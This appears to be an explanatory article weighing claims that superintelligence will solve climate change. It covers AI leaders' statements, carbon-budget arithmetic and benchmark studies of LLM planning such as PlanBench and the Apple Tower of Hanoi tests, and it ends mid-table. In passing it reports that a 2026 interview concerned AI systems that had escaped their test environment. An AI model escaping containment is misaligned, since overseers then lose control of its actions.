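# Superintelligence timelines and the claim that AI will solve climate change: how expert views compare

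## What the claim says and what solving climate change would require

Several leaders of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) expect to build systems far more capable than people, perhaps within a decade, and say these systems could solve climate change. Some people conclude that development should go faster. Other experts doubt that such systems are close, or think the world already has most of the ideas it needs and is slow to use them. Some argue that building AI is making warming worse. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

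### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Neither term has an agreed test. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of published expert statements, describes AGI as systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, which is a higher bar if it includes manual work. It gives two readings of superintelligence. One is AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain. The other, which is much more demanding, is AI that surpasses all of humanity combined.

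An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Many people who expect superintelligence soon expect it to come this way. Once AI systems do most of the research, the pace no longer depends on the number of human researchers, and each improved system speeds up work on the next. Shortages of computing power or electricity could still slow the process, although Amadori and colleagues report the counterargument that AI might also speed up chip design and production.

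A forecast date means little without the forecaster's definition, because two forecasters who agree on how fast AI is improving can still give dates years apart. One measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Amadori and colleagues cite an early 2025 measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. If one forecaster calls a system AGI when its time horizon reaches a working day of 8 hours, and another when it reaches a working year of about 2,000 hours, the second threshold is 250 times the first, which takes about eight more doublings to reach. On the same trend, the second forecaster's date would fall about 56 months, or nearly five years, after the first's. If the doubling time were half as long, the dates would still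 be more than two years apart.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the climate case for faster AI development runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence comes soon.
2. It finds what the world needs in order to solve climate change.
3. People deploy what it finds in time.
4. Building and running it does less harm to the climate than it prevents.
5. So development should go faster.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each of these. For the arrival date, there are measured trends in what AI systems can do, tests that show where they fail, and models of how fast AI research would go once machines did it. Whether a superintelligence would find the missing answers is harder to study, since nobody can examine a system that does not exist. The closest substitutes are the record of existing AI in science and an inventory of which answers are missing. If engineers already know how to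 make most of the emissions cuts, a lack of discoveries is not causing the delay. For deployment, there is the history of how long earlier energy technologies took to spread and how permits, money and politics slowed them. Weighing the harm done against the harm prevented is difficult because data centres emit now, while most of the savings are projections.

A person can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, which also depends on how one weighs the climate benefit of an earlier date against any dangers that speed adds. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that AI will solve the climate crisis but has called for a slower pace.

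In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), the philosophers and computer scientists Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues call the expectation of AGI soon "baseless". They argue that nobody can give a roadmap to it and that bottlenecks may lie in hardware, data or parts of cognitive science that no one has yet worked out. They see little reason to think that such a system would come before it is too late for the climate. They also expect AI's energy demand to reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. The missing roadmap is a better reason to be unsure of the date than to be confident that it is far off. Their point about timing holds even if AGI is closer than they think, because a wait of just ten years would do harm, which is fairly easy to estimate.

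### Why warming follows total emissions

Carbon dioxide (CO2) accumulates in the air because plants, soils and the ocean take up only roughly half of what people emit each year. Much of the rest stays there for centuries. The CO2 concentration will average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 percent above its pre-industrial level, according to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the November release from Global Carbon Budget, an international team of scientists who tally emissions every year.

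Temperature depends far more on the total CO2 that people have emitted since industrialisation began than on the emissions of any single year. The relationship is nearly linear, with each additional 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, billion tonnes) of CO2 adding about 0.45°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific assessment body, gave that best estimate in 2021, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

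A fall in yearly emissions slows the rise in temperature but does not reverse it. An invention that permanently halved CO2 emissions would roughly halve the rate of CO2-driven warming. The warming stops only near net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they put in. After that, the cooling effect of the ocean absorbing CO2 roughly cancels the warming effect of the ocean catching up with the heat already trapped. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the October 2026 summary of the newest scenarios from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In these scenarios, temperatures peak at about the time that CO2 emissions reach net zero, which happens around 2050 on the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers open.

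### Emissions and warming in autumn 2026

People often confuse two totals for annual emissions. UNEP counts all greenhouse gases and expresses them as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect (GtCO2e). Its total for 2025 is 58.4 GtCO2e, give or take 5.5, which is 0.1 below the 2024 total, a difference far too small to show a trend. The Global Carbon Budget counts only CO2 and reports 42.8 Gt in 2025 and a projected 43.3 Gt in 2026, which would be a record. Of the 2026 total, 38.2 Gt comes from fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 Gt from changes in land use such as deforestation. The figure of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt applies to the CO2 total.

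Fossil emissions alone will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, with a range from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Much of the fall comes from oil, after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Peat fires and forest loss in south-east Asia pushed land-use emissions up. One year is poor evidence of a trend. A better sign is that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. This is nearly enough to hold fossil emissions level, but bringing them to zero would take far more.

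UNEP expects warming to reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports a figure of 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their latest pledges. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who helped write the UNEP report, gives 2.1°C for the most optimistic case, in which every country also meets its net-zero target. Rogelj (2026) blames policy reversals in the United States for most of the worsening since the year before.

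The 2015 Paris Agreement committed governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. UNEP now calls a breach of 1.5°C, measured as an average over decades, "imminent and unavoidable". The Global Carbon Budget puts the remaining allowance for 1.5°C at 150 Gt of CO2, which would last about three and a half years at the present rate of emissions. UNEP still thinks the breach could be temporary, with a 66 percent chance of holding the peak to 1.7 or 1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require much larger cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels than countries have pledged.

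| By | Lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | Staying below 2°C | Latest pledges, fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 11% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 24% | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% | 37% | no figure |

The shortfall in 2035 is 16 GtCO2e against the new overshoot path, but would have been 25 GtCO2e against the path UNEP used a year earlier. Rogelj warns against reading this as progress, since the shortfall shrank only because the new path allows more emissions in 2035.

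The 2035 row matters most for the AI argument. On the overshoot path, the world should already have cut almost half of its emissions by the time a superintelligence arrived in that year.

### What ten years of waiting costs

Suppose that countries held emissions level for ten years while they waited for AI to supply the answer. With round numbers, the extra warming is

10 years × 40 Gt a year × 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt = 0.18°C.

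The 2026 emissions figure raises this a little:

10 years × 43.3 Gt a year × 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt = 0.19°C.

The second input, warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, can also be checked against a recent UNEP estimate that every five years at current emission levels add around 200 Gt of CO2 and around 0.1°C to peak warming. That works out at 0.5°C per 1,000 Gt, which would put the warming from ten years at 0.22°C. But both of UNEP's numbers are rounded, and 200 Gt at the older rate of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt gives 0.09°C, which also rounds to 0.1°C. The newer figure is therefore consistent with the older rate and gives no strong reason to replace it. About 0.2°C is a fair central estimate for ten years, and the IPCC's likely range gives 0.12 to 0.27°C. UNEP's projections for current policies and for fully met pledges also differ by 0.2°C.

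Compared with starting now, starting the same decline in emissions ten years later adds exactly ten years of emissions at today's rate, whatever the shape of the decline. Counting ten full years of emissions therefore doesn't overstate the loss, even though nobody expects emissions to stop tomorrow.

Waiting could still be the better choice if AI made the later decline in emissions much steeper. A straight-line fall to zero over thirty years, starting now, emits about 650 Gt. Ten years of waiting uses up 433 Gt of that and leaves 217 Gt, which a straight-line fall exhausts in ten years. AI would therefore have to make a thirty-year transformation of the world's energy, industry and land use possible in ten years just to limit warming to the same level as starting now. Countries don't have to choose, though, since they can cut emissions while companies build AI.

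The calculation also gives an upper limit on the benefit of reaching superintelligence sooner. If it came one year sooner and the whole decline in emissions started one year sooner as a result, the world would avoid about 0.02°C of warming.

A decade of delay would also be hard to make up. Glen Peters, of the climate research centre CICERO in Oslo, points out that with the world essentially at 1.5°C, somebody must later remove a tonne for every tonne emitted today. Peters (2026) estimates that at a net removal of 5 Gt a year, one year of present emissions takes eight years to undo. At that rate, undoing the emissions from ten years of waiting would take about 87 years.

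### Four meanings of "solve"

People who say AI will solve climate change may mean any of four things, which differ in how they affect the atmosphere and how much of the work is discovery.

If solving climate change means removing its cause, it requires cutting emissions to net zero. That means replacing nearly everything that now burns coal, oil or gas and ending most deforestation. AI might help make batteries cheaper, run power grids better or find new ways to make steel and cement. People would still have to build all of it, and the obstacles to building it may remain after the discoveries are made.

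Removing carbon from the air is the only one of the four that can lower the CO2 concentration faster than nature does. UNEP's overshoot path relies on roughly 320 Gt of removal over the century. New forests already take up a substantial amount, though only about half of what permanent deforestation releases. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 out of the air, remove roughly 2 million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Budget. Reaching 5 Gt a year by these methods alone would require more than a two-thousandfold increase. Some climate activists strongly oppose relying on removal at all and want fossil fuels phased out instead (Al-Monitor, 2026). A cheaper chemical process would help, and removal is perhaps where a scientific breakthrough could change the most, but the process would then have to run on the scale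 of the oil industry.

Reflecting sunlight cools the planet without reducing CO2. Researchers most often discuss spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere, as volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. This method could work within a few years, faster than any other option. But the particles fall, so someone would have to keep replacing them, and if they stopped suddenly, the warming the particles had masked would return quickly. The ocean would also keep acidifying, and rainfall could shift in ways that harm some countries. Better climate models might reduce the uncertainty about those side effects, but they would not settle who may decide to use the method.

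Adapting means reducing the harm from warming through sea walls, heat-tolerant crops, and earlier storm warnings. Much of this is local, helps immediately, and needs no agreement between rival states. But adaptation does not change the temperature. It also has limits, because every further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible changes, such as the loss of ice sheets and coral reefs.

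## What company leaders have promised

Leaders of AI companies usually make their promises about AI and climate change in a sentence or two, in an essay or interview about something else. These remarks are easy to exaggerate. Wondering whether AI could design a better battery is different from claiming that AI will end global warming, and neither implies that governments can relax about emissions in the meantime.

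The promises vary in strength. The weakest is that AI will make existing climate work faster or cheaper. A stronger one is that AI will supply a technology without which the world would reach net zero much later or not at all. The strongest is that AI makes other climate policy less urgent, so countries can delay emissions cuts or accept more pollution from data centres because AI will more than make up for it. This last claim does not follow from the others, because CO2 keeps accumulating until the technology arrives.

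### Altman on intelligence and energy

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the best-known version of the promise in *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024 (Altman, 2024). He wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days" or take longer, but that he was confident of getting there. Counted from that date, "a few thousand days" could mean March 2030 (2,000 days), December 2032 (3,000 days) or June 2038 (5,000 days).

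Altman mentions the climate much later in the essay, in one sentence. He lists "fixing the climate" with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics as triumphs that "will eventually become commonplace". He is firm that it will happen but vague about when. His estimate of a few thousand days applies only to superintelligence, so the essay does not promise a repaired climate by the early 2030s.

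He names no technology and does not explain what "fixing" means. His evidence is that deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, "got predictably better with scale". That is a reason to expect better AI, but he does not address whether better AI would lower emissions.

Altman also makes his promise conditional on energy. He expects great things from nearly limitless intelligence combined with abundant energy, with the first producing ideas and the second making it possible to carry them out. If that energy is clean, the world will already have done most of the work of cutting emissions, but if it comes from gas turbines, it will make warming worse. Altman, who had already invested in the fusion company Helion, said at Davos in January 2024 that future AI would need a breakthrough in nuclear fusion and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough", according to Popular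 Science's *Sam Altman*, an article on AI's power needs. By his account, then, before AI can help fix the climate, it needs an energy breakthrough that would itself do much of the fixing.

Altman later gave more dates and said less about climate. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that intelligence and energy would both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two and good governance, he added, "we can theoretically have anything else". The essay never mentions the climate. It puts the electricity use of an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. That is tiny, but total use also depends on the number of queries and the energy used for training.

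In late 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI will start to feel like superintelligence once it makes scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own. He expected this to become very plausible within another couple of years. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was predicting that the cognitive capacity inside data centres could exceed all human capacity outside them by late 2028.

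These three dates are for different things, so they don't show a single forecast moving closer. A system could make discoveries beyond human reach in a few fields without being superintelligent in the full sense. The 2028 prediction is about a total quantity, which a vast number of moderately capable systems could reach. None of the three predictions includes a date when emissions would start to fall.

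### Amodei on cheaper mitigation

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about the climate a month after Altman's first essay, at greater length and with more qualifications, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He picked five areas where AI could do the most for human life, and climate change was not one of them. He gave it one paragraph in the section on economic development and poverty, because warming will hurt poor countries most.

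Amodei expects AI to improve technologies that "slow or prevent climate change" and names carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, which would reduce the need for factory farming. These cover two of the four meanings of "solve", cutting emissions and taking carbon out of the air. He concedes that technology is not the only thing holding progress back, but sees good reason to think that AI-enhanced research will make mitigation "far less costly and disruptive" and that this will remove many objections to it.

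Amodei was guessing at what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought such a system could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer, so the earliest window is 2031 to 2036. He gave numbers for some of his other guesses in the same chapter, such as half of AI's health benefits reaching the poorest countries in that period, but he gave no tonnes, cost or share of emissions for the climate.

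Amodei gives reasons to expect smarter research to help biology a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and he notes that the same few people often make several of them. Some discoveries also came long after they were possible. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes. This suggests that biology lacks talent. Amodei does not make the same case for energy, where it would be harder to make. Solar panels became cheap largely through decades of small improvements and ever larger factories, and there was no overlooked discovery like CRISPR gene editing that a cleverer researcher could have made in 1990.

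His own list of limits on intelligence also applies here. Experiments on hardware and materials take time however clever the experimenter is, data may be missing, and people may refuse to change their habits or their laws. He cites nuclear power, a low-carbon source of electricity, as one example of a technology that works but that regulation or "misplaced fears" have held back.

Overall, Amodei says AI will help a great deal, and he comes close to saying it will supply the decisive technology. He does not say that other policy can wait. Cheaper emissions cuts are, if anything, a reason to make more of them. He later argued, in 2026, for slower AI development.

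### Hassabis on batteries and Huang on fossil fuels

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has a narrower hope. *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), an article by Noah Gordon in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, cites a January 2025 interview with the news site Semafor in which Hassabis talked about materials design and wondered whether AI might deliver the "perfect battery". Better batteries would store solar power for use at night and help electric vehicles replace petrol ones, but they would do little about cement, deforestation or methane from cattle.

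Of the four leaders, Hassabis has the strongest scientific record. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is evidence that AI can solve a scientific problem that researchers had failed to solve for decades. It is weaker evidence about batteries, because computer prediction is only the first step in developing a good battery material, which must also survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make by the tonne.

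Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. The New York Times published his podcast interview with the columnist Ezra Klein on 23 September 2026. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes the interview as mostly about AI systems that had escaped their test environment. In the climate remarks that Jacobin quotes, Huang first admitted that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel". He then said that the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy in the decade ahead, and advised anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI".

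Huang deserves credit for acknowledging a downside, since the others mention none in their climate remarks. Four or five years from the interview is 2030 or 2031, and on the United Nations' lowest-overshoot path, greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 are 18 percent below their 2025 level. If "we" means the world, it is hard to see how Huang's forecast and that path could both come true. If he meant the United States or the AI industry, cuts elsewhere could offset the increase.

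If the extra fuel adds 1 Gt of CO2 a year, about 2.6 percent of present fossil emissions, five years of it would cause about 0.002°C of warming, at 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt. Nobody would notice that, but power plants last for decades, and thirty years of the same extra emissions would cause about 0.014°C. The amount of warming therefore depends heavily on whether the new plants close when the clean energy arrives, which Huang's advice does not cover.

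Huang also leaves the choice of technology open. "It could be solar, it could be nuclear," he told Klein, and he went on to mention fission, fusion and hydropower. Most of these already exist. If the answer turns out to be solar panels or dams, AI would have to contribute in some way other than inventing it. Huang's words are consistent with at least two ways: AI could speed up research, or its demand for electricity could pay for new clean power plants.

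Gordon considers this a new rhetoric of climate obstruction. He compares it with the work of William Nordhaus, the Nobel-winning economist who built one of the first integrated assessment models, which combine economic growth, emissions, warming and climate damage in one calculation. In 2013 Nordhaus assumed that a "backstop technology" could replace all fossil fuels, without saying what it would be. The comparison is only partly apt, because Nordhaus put a price on his backstop and still used his model to recommend a carbon tax, while Huang gave no price and recommended more AI.

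When Klein cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI destroys society, Huang replied that it was not grounded in science or research, as Dina reports. Huang's own climate forecast would probably not meet that standard. He does accept some limits on AI development, and said in the same interview that laboratories which cannot contain their experiments should shut down.

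### Who claims what

| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "solve" | Not stated | Cutting emissions, removing carbon | Cutting emissions | Cutting emissions |
| Technology named | None, but needs abundant energy | Carbon removal, clean energy, lab-grown meat | Batteries | Almost any clean source |
| Date for the climate | "Eventually" | 5–10 years after powerful AI | None | The next decade, after a rise in fossil fuel use |
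| Evidence offered | AI improves with scale | General argument about research, no climate figures | None, raised as a possibility | None |
| What the speaker gains | Demand for OpenAI's products and data centres, fusion investment | Demand for Anthropic's products | Demand for Google's AI | Chip sales |
| Strength of claim | Decisive technology | Help, close to decisive technology | Help, perhaps decisive for storage | Help, with a hint that other policy is less urgent |

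None of the four says outright that AI makes other climate policy less urgent. Huang comes closest because he accepts more fossil fuel use now and recommends more AI, but he does not tell governments to drop any climate policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did argue for betting on AI instead of restraining it.

Milder versions are common. Jacobin quotes the investor Reid Hoffman, who says AI "could help the people building fusion power", and reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, thinks AI could improve the science of cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. People who aren't selling AI also make the weakest claim. A team led by the economist Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics thinks AI could improve weather forecasts, get more out of solar and wind power, and make alternative proteins more competitive.

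All four leaders would profit if the public believed them. In the 2024 essay where he promises to fix the climate, Altman also calls for more chips, energy and data centres, and warns that without them people will fight wars over scarce AI. Boak (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, puts Nvidia's value at roughly $5 trillion and quotes Huang's wish "that everybody use AI". Amodei raises the problem himself, admitting that AI companies praising AI can "come off like propagandists".

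OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, calling the company "the most interested party" in the debate. Velasco saw this as a reason to check the paper's claims, but not to dismiss them.

### An audit of industry claims

In *The AI climate hoax* (2026), Ketan Joshi, an independent climate and energy analyst, sorted claims that AI benefits the climate according to the kind of AI involved and looked at the evidence behind each. A group of environmental organisations commissioned the work and released it in February, shortly before an international AI summit in New Delhi.

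Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, co-wrote an opinion article saying that AI could prevent 5 to 10 percent of emissions by 2030. Based on the 2025 total of 58.4 GtCO2e, that is 2.9 to 5.8 GtCO2e, and the lower end is about what the European Union emits in a year. Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI’s Climate Benefits* (2026) reports that Joshi traced the figure to a paper by Google and the consulting firm BCG, and found that BCG's analysis was little more than a blog post.

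Climate Action Against Disinformation's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate* covers 154 claims from companies such as Google and Microsoft and from institutions such as the International Energy Agency. Only 26 percent (about 40 claims) cited published academic papers, while 36 percent (about 55) cited nothing and the remaining 38 percent relied on other sources.

The Green Web Foundation, one of the groups behind the audit, announced that 74 percent of the industry's claims were "unproven". This overstates what the audit found, because the figure includes every claim that did not cite an academic paper. A company can measure a real saving in its own buildings and never publish it in a journal, and a published paper can be wrong. Counting claims also gives a trivial saving the same weight as Google's 5 to 10 percent. The audit's funders have a stake in the result, since they campaign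 against fossil fuels or for greener computing. Still, the 36 percent of claims with no evidence are hard to defend, because a company with good evidence would want to cite it.

Joshi's more important finding is that most of the claimed benefits came from older and smaller systems, such as machine learning that predicts a wind farm's output or tunes a cooling system. He thinks most of the new harm probably comes from generative AI, which produces text and images. He found no case in which a consumer product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. The audit cannot show what a future superintelligence would do. But when a company defends a new data centre for chatbots by pointing to savings from a wind-forecasting model, it is citing the benefits of a different technology.

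## Tests of whether current systems can plan and reason

Finding a cheaper way to make steel, or to take carbon out of the air, is a long project that requires choosing an approach, predicting the result of each step, noticing mistakes and changing course. Some computer scientists argue that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot do this, however well they write. If these scientists are right, bigger versions of today's systems will not produce a superintelligence, and the first premise of the climate case for faster AI development is false.

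### LeCun on world models, Kambhampati on retrieval

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded. An LLM learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. LeCun thinks that a system trained this way lacks a world model, an internal model that predicts how an action would change a situation. Planning depends on such a model because a planner has to compare the results of actions before taking any of them.

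He has also long made an argument from arithmetic. Suppose an LLM goes wrong with a small probability e at each token and can never recover. The chance of producing n tokens without an error is then

(1 − e)^n.

With one error per 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct. With one error per 1,000 tokens, the chance falls to 0.005 percent. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent and doesn't show how low the error rate can go. A system that checks its own work can correct its errors, and better training lowers the error rate.

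LeCun still calls LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported from a July conference in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, but he has become more specific about what they cannot do. Speaking in Seoul on 12 October, he granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most real-world events are far harder to predict. A Chinese report of the talk, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), quotes his example of driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. In another report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he contrasts AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. LeCun has a stake in the argument because AMI Labs is building world models as the alternative to LLMs. He called one of his opponents, Dario Amodei,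 "deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a former president of the main American AI society, has studied automated planning for decades. He argues that LLMs retrieve plans instead of constructing them. In his view, they are trained on a vast number of plans and produce something similar to those written for similar problems. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he praised LLMs as "amazing idea generators" but saw nothing in their training that would give them principled reasoning. The retrieval claim is testable, because a system that only retrieves plans should fail on a problem that looks unfamiliar even when its logic is no harder.

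In late 2024 AI companies began to release reasoning models, which improve their answers by first writing out long workings. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, warn against reading these workings as a record of thought. By July 2026 Kambhampati had turned to what makes these models work, in an invited talk to a planning workshop, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (2026). He argues that training against verifiers, which are programs that check answers, gradually builds the verifiers' knowledge into the model and so improves its guesses. If that is right, progress should be fastest on problems that a program can check.

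### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Kambhampati's group built a set of tests called *PlanBench* (2022) to find out whether LLMs could plan. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, a toy problem that planning researchers have used for half a century. The model gets a description of some blocks, the moves it may make and the arrangement it has to reach. If B sits on A and the goal is to have A on B, a correct plan is to unstack B from A, put B down, pick up A and stack A on B. A program then carries out the model's plan and checks that each move is legal and that the blocks end up in the right place.

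Such problems are common on the internet, so a model might produce a correct plan from memory. The group therefore made a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same rules but misleading names. "Pick up" became "attack", "put down" became "succumb", "stack" became "overcome" and "unstack" became "feast". A third version used random strings as names. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible moves by fixed rules, solves all three equally well because it ignores what the names mean.

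GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and hardly any of the renamed ones, as one would expect if it relied on retrieval. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a paper from Kambhampati's group, reports that o1 solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 41 percent (247 of 600) when given one worked example. With random names and no example, it solved 37 percent (224 of 600). The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 took between 82 and 111 seconds on the renamed problems.

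The drop shows that o1 relied heavily on familiar words, but not that it only retrieved text, since 37 percent on random strings is high for a system that only does that. People also reason better about familiar things. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s, most people fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers but succeed when it concerns the drinking age.

### Apple's puzzles

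In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed criticism of reasoning models. They distrusted mathematics tests because the questions may appear in the training data, so they used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

One was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs, largest at the bottom, sits on the first of three pegs, and the player has to move it to the third, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs it takes seven moves: small to the third peg, medium to the second, small onto medium, large to the third, small to the first, medium onto large, small onto medium. The same trick works for any number. To move n discs, move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves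 T is therefore

T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2^n − 1.

Each extra disc roughly doubles the work. Five discs need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million.

The team ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and used a simulator to check every move. Any legal solution counted, even a roundabout one. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and neither solved any large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

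The models also wrote out less of their reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the collapse came at about the same problem size.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the results echoed both his own arguments and Kambhampati's. The Tower of Hanoi results, at least, fit LeCun's argument better, because a model that fails even when given the method has trouble carrying out a plan rather than finding one. The results from River Crossing, another of the puzzles, fit Kambhampati's argument better. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's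 agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude almost always solved five-disc towers, which take 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and typically went wrong by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

### Which replies to Apple hold

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in response that the experiment was at fault. Alex Lawsen wrote the comment with Claude Opus, an AI model. The comment makes several points, some stronger than others.

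His complaint about River Crossing is correct. Apple gave the models zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. The Apple team dropped these sizes from a revised version of the paper. The models' failure at three pairs still counts, because that puzzle is solvable.

Lawsen's point about output limits holds only for the largest towers. He counts about ten tokens for each move, which gives the lengths below.

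| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always succeeded |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Typical first error around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Typical first error by about move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Claude's first error before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | The list no longer fits in 64,000 tokens |

An earlier draft of the comment assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again at every step. That would have put the limit at six or seven discs, which is where models start to fail, but Lawsen withdrew the assumption after readers pointed out that models do not work this way. He now concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short on purpose. Some do write that they will stop to avoid going on too long. But the moves in a shortened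 list would still be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists. They did remove towers of more than 12 discs from the revised version of their paper.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc tower. In a small number of trials, nearly all of the programs worked, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens. That is enough for practical purposes, because an engineer with 32,767 moves to make would also write a program. But it does little to refute Kambhampati, because the Tower of Hanoi program is in many textbooks and a model could have retrieved it.

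Another suggested explanation was that models pick each token partly at random, so a long list will eventually contain a slip. The Apple team tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token. The model then collapsed at eight discs, whereas with the randomness on, it solved 18 percent of the eight-disc towers and collapsed at nine. Random slips therefore don't explain the failures.

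Apple's main finding still holds for the models it tested, which lost track of long but simple procedures far earlier than any length limit would have forced them to. The study covered only one generation of models, so it could not establish whether such systems will always have this limitation.

### Planning scores since then

Later models have done far better on harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's block problems had at most five blocks and solutions of up to 16 steps. The models could not use tools or write programs. A checking program rejected any plan that contained an error, and three classical planners tried the same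 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The researchers then replaced all names with random strings and ran everything again.

| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
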